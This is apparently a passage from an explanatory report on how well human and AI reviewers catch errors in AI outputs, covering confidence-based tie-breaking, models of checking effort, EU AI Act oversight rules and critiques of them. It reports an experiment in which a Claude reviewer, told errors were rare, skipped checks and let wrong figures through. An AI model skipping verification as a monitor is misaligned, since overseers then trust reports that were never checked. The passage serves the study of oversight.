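When one reviewer wants to pass an output and another wants to reject it, the manager could side with whoever is surer. This approach has some support from *Optimally interacting minds* (2010), in which Bahrami and colleagues had pairs of people judge brief images and discuss their disagreements. Pairs with similar visual ability did better together than either person alone, but pairs with very different abilities did worse than their better member.

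Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, showed that the conversation wasn't necessary. He had 38 people do the same kind of task alone and paired them by accuracy. For each image, he took the more confident person's answer, after adjusting the confidence ratings so that people who habitually gave high ones didn't dominate. These answers were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair.

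He then looked at experiments in which people compared the lengths of lines or the areas of shapes. The experiments included many items chosen to fool most people.

| Share of answers that were right | Items most people got right | Items most people got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Better member of each pair | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| More confident answer | 85.9% | 19.9% |
| Less confident answer | 79.2% | 31.9% |

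On the misleading items, the less confident answer was the better choice. Koriat proposes that people feel confident when most of the considerations that come to mind support the same answer. Other people tend to think of the same considerations, so confidence shows how popular an answer is likely to be, not whether it is true. When two people disagree, the more confident one will usually be right about whether Oslo or Copenhagen is the capital of Norway, but is more likely to be wrong about whether Canberra or Sydney is the capital of Australia.

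By these figures, taking the more confident answer improves overall accuracy as long as fewer than about a third of the items are misleading. But the items that matter for oversight are the few outputs that contain errors, and many of those may be misleading. A fluent, plausible mistake by a language model could easily fool most reviewers and leave the one who doubts it unsure.

Siding with the more confident reviewer can also erase the benefit of having a second one. If two independent reviewers each catch 60% of 50 errors, they find 42 in total, of which 18 are caught by both and 24 by only one. A company that stops every output either reviewer flags catches all 42. If it instead sides with the more confident reviewer, and confidence is uninformative, it catches only half of the 24, for a total of 30, the same number one reviewer would have caught alone. If the reviewer who missed the error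 is the more confident one in two-thirds of the disagreements, the total falls to 26.

Stopping everything that either reviewer flags also stops some correct outputs. If each reviewer independently flags 10% of the correct outputs by mistake, the company will stop 19% of them, or about 180 of 950. It could use the reviewers' stated confidence to dismiss some of these false alarms, but it would also miss some real errors. When there is time, the company can check the source again if the reviewers disagree. Discussion alone won't always settle a disagreement correctly. Norwegian radiologists discussed and dismissed the images of 117 women who later developed interval cancers.

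A reviewer may also answer the same question differently on a second look. When Koriat took the more confident of two answers a person gave a week apart, accuracy on the ordinary items was only 1.3 points higher than that person's average. People tended to repeat their own answers, so a colleague's opinion is usually more useful than a second look by the same reviewer.

### Deciding how hard to check

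A reviewer who expects few errors has less reason to search for them. Her expectation depends partly on her own misses, because errors she doesn't notice can make the machine seem more reliable than it is.

In Lijo's model of this choice, a draft contains an error with probability *q*. If there is an error, the reviewer takes κ minutes on average to find it, and her chance of still having missed it after *V* minutes of checking is *e*^(−*V*/κ). An error she finds takes *R* minutes to repair, while one she misses takes up *c* minutes later. She chooses the checking time that minimises the expected total time.

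The reviewer should ideally keep checking until the chance that the draft still contains an undetected error falls to *q*† = κ/(*c* − *R*), which takes κ ln(*q*/*q*†) minutes. If errors take five minutes to find (κ), ten minutes to repair (*R*) and ten hours to deal with if missed (*c*), *q*† is 0.85%, so 0.85% of drafts will go out with an error. A better machine saves the reviewer time, but it doesn't reduce the number of errors she lets through until it is so reliable that she stops checking altogether.

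Suppose she thinks errors are *m* times rarer than they are. She stops when she believes the remaining risk is 0.85%, but the true risk is *m* times that, so she lets through *m* times as many errors. The table applies Lijo's formulas to 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong.

| Share of outputs she thinks are wrong | Minutes she checks each one | Errors she misses, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (correct) | 8.9 | 8.5 |
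| 2.5% | 5.4 | 17 |
| 1.25% | 1.9 | 34 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 50 |

In the last row, the over-trusting reviewer thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are, but she misses only about six times as many as the accurate reviewer. This is because she has stopped checking and already misses every error. The factor *m* applies only while both reviewers still check.

Reviewers also lose more time by trusting the machine too much than by trusting it too little. When errors are common enough for both reviewers to check, a reviewer who thinks they are ten times rarer than they are loses 33.5 minutes per draft overall, although she seems to save about 12. One who thinks they are ten times more common loses only seven minutes. A reviewer who is unsure how reliable the machine is should therefore lean towards overestimating its error rate.

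Lijo's model takes the reviewer's belief about the error rate as given, but a reviewer might base that belief on the errors she catches. Suppose 3% of outputs are wrong and she starts with the correct belief. In the first 1,000 outputs, she catches 21 or 22 of the 30 errors, so she concludes that about 2.2% of outputs are wrong and checks the next 1,000 less carefully. She then catches fewer errors and lowers her estimate again. Ignoring luck, Lijo's formulas imply that she will stop checking after seven batches, convinced that errors are extremely rare. If 5% of outputs are wrong, her estimate stabilizes instead, and she ends up missing about 11 of 50 errors per batch, rather than the 8.5 she would miss with a correct belief.

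The exact factor *m* depends on Lijo's assumption about how people search, but he proves that over-trust never leads to more checking or fewer missed errors, no matter how the chance of finding an error grows with time. He also assumes that a reviewer will find any error if she searches long enough, which is false for an error she lacks the knowledge to recognise. A realistic belief about the machine may not be enough to prevent missed errors either, since the students in Skitka's study underestimated their aid's reliability and still missed many of its failures.

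### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo tested the direction of this effect on AI reviewers, not people. A Claude model checked short financial briefs, each with nine figures that it could look up in company filings. Under its instructions, each lookup took three minutes and a missed error wasted ten hours. Checking every figure therefore saves time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error.

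In the main comparison, 30% of the 40 briefs contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer this, it caught all 12 errors. When he told it that only 3% did, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews and missed nine of the errors, so 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

The reviewer did not become worse at recognising errors, since it corrected the brief whenever it looked up a line that revealed the wrong figure. Lijo repeated the test with an added instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but this made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer labelled the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

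The experiment supports the prediction that over-trust leads to less checking and more misses, but it doesn't test the factor *m*. At a true error rate of 3%, skipping the check would have been cheaper, so the reviewer was largely following its instructions. It also tended to check everything or nothing when Lijo told it the true error rate. Human reviewers don't usually have such explicit prices and may respond more gradually.

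### When the reviewer doesn't pay for the miss

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to give a task to an AI and how carefully to verify the result. In the paper's example, the AI succeeds 65% of the time. If workers believe it succeeds 70% of the time, more kinds of worker delegate when they shouldn't, and AI lowers the value of their work to the employer in more cases. If they believe it succeeds only 60% of the time, AI does less harm but also brings fewer benefits.

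So far, this agrees with Lijo. But Huang and colleagues also show that AI can make a worker less valuable to her employer even if she knows exactly how reliable it is. She weighs her effort against her own loss from a mistake, which may be much smaller than her employer's. Lijo's formulas can produce the same effect. If a missed error loses the company 600 minutes but the reviewer only 60, she starts checking at an error rate of 10% instead of 0.85%. When 5% of outputs are wrong, she checks nothing, even though she knows the error rate exactly.

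In Huang's model, a small difference in how well people verify can also shift them from checking carefully to not checking at all. These are mathematical results with illustrative numbers, not observations of workers. But they suggest that correcting reviewers' beliefs will achieve little if the reviewers have no time to check or nothing to lose by missing an error.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

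The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) adds that Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority.

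Article 14 doesn't set a minimum detection rate or require anyone to measure how many errors overseers miss. A regulator could argue that "effectively" implies some evidence of effectiveness, but the article doesn't specify what evidence would be enough. An overseer can be trained and have the power to reject any output, and still not notice which ones she should reject.

The AI Act's duty concerning automation bias is especially hard to apply. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that it will be difficult to enforce, and that the Act neglects how design and working conditions cause the bias by focusing on providers. Awareness of the bias may also do little by itself. In Skitka's study, telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions did not reliably reduce their errors.

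Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition at a distance, before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Working separately prevents one reviewer from copying the other, but both may still mistake the same lookalike for the suspect.

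These requirements don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

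The delay happened partly because European standards bodies had missed their deadlines for the technical standards. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, so the remaining standards could still specify how to test whether overseers catch errors.

Yorke examined 37 documents from UK and EU bodies and found that both the UK and EU bodies expect testing and human oversight. But they don't consistently say how organisations should report which outputs reach a human reviewer, even though reviewers can catch errors only in the outputs they see.

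### Has anyone tested the overseers?

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that such rules depend on abilities that policymakers have assumed people have. Of the 41 documents he examined, mostly laws and proposed laws, 20 restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. None required tests of how well people and the algorithm worked together before an agency started using it. He wrote when the AI Act was still a draft, but the final Article 14 doesn't explicitly require such tests either.

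Some guidance treats frequent disagreement with the algorithm as a sign that oversight is meaningful. Green objects that people often override algorithms when they shouldn't. In the worked example, a reviewer who rejected 30 of the 1,000 outputs at random would catch only one or two errors but would have the same override rate as a reviewer who caught 30.

His main concern is that an overseer gives people a false sense of security about a bad system. Suppose a hospital will accept an AI system only if at most 1% of the outputs that reach patients are wrong. The system errs 5% of the time. If the hospital believes its reviewers catch 90% of errors, it expects an error rate of 0.5% after review and adopts the system. If they actually catch 60%, the rate is 2.1%. The reviewers reduce the number of errors, but the hospital would have rejected the system if it had known how many they miss.

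The overseer may then take the blame. After police in Detroit arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators. Green thinks the people who chose the system were more responsible. He proposes that before adopting an algorithm, agencies show that it is suitable and that people can oversee it, using experiments with ordinary people and then with the professionals who will do the job. The public or its representatives would have to approve the plan, and the agency would keep monitoring the results.

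Much of Green's evidence, however, concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. Overseers can't look up the answer to that question the way they can check a letter against a medical chart, so his evidence doesn't show that every kind of oversight fails. Green says that how far oversight can improve is an open question, and he cites a study in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

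People may also have good reasons to want a human overseer even if she catches few errors. She can consider circumstances that the algorithm ignores, and people affected by a decision can ask her to explain it. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* calls oversight a necessary safeguard while criticising the AI Act's assumptions about human judgment. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) similarly accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have harmful incentives, and argues that institutions should design their roles with that in mind.

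These replies defend having an overseer but don't assume she is effective. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework from a research seminar, says that effective oversight requires ways to evaluate it. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argues that the law should require such tests. The replies differ from Green mainly on what should happen before the evidence exists. He would make agencies wait, which protects people from an untested system but delays any benefits if the system and its overseers turn out to work well.

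### When confidence reports are worth collecting

Confidence reports have advantages over measuring the errors reviewers miss, which is slower and often imprecise. Reviewers can rate their confidence in every item within seconds, before an output reaches anyone.

Reviewers may also know things that would take an auditor much longer to discover. A reviewer knows if somebody interrupted her halfway through a page, or if a letter concerns a disease she has never treated. Confidence ratings are sometimes very informative, as they were when members of the public judged whether photographs were real.

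The strongest case for using confidence reports is therefore to choose items for extra checks. A company can test whether this works for its own reviewers by having an auditor recheck the 97 passed items that a reviewer was least sure about, along with 97 chosen at random from the rest of the items she passed. If the doubtful items contain eight of her 20 misses, an auditor who catches every error will find eight in that group and about one in the random group. If her doubts are uninformative, the auditor will find about two in each. These numbers are small, so the company should combine several batches before drawing a conclusion.

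Reviewers are more likely to rate their confidence honestly if nothing bad happens to them when they admit doubt. If a reviewer's doubts delay a product or count against her at an appraisal, she has a reason to say she is sure. She should also give her rating before she hears a colleague's opinion, or it may reflect the colleague's confidence instead of her own.

A company can safely let a reviewer's low confidence trigger extra checks, but it shouldn't let high confidence cancel random checks. The reviewer will miss some errors in items she feels sure about, and the company can find those only if it keeps checking such items. Random checks also provide evidence that could show her confidence is misplaced.

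Reviewers' estimates of how many errors they caught overall need more caution. If a reviewer says she probably missed a lot, a manager has good reason to order another review. If she says she caught 90%, the manager should treat that figure as untested until the company has compared her earlier estimates with measured results on similar work. The company must also repeat the comparison when it changes its AI model, because a reviewer who learned to spot the old model's mistakes may feel just as sure of catching the new one's.
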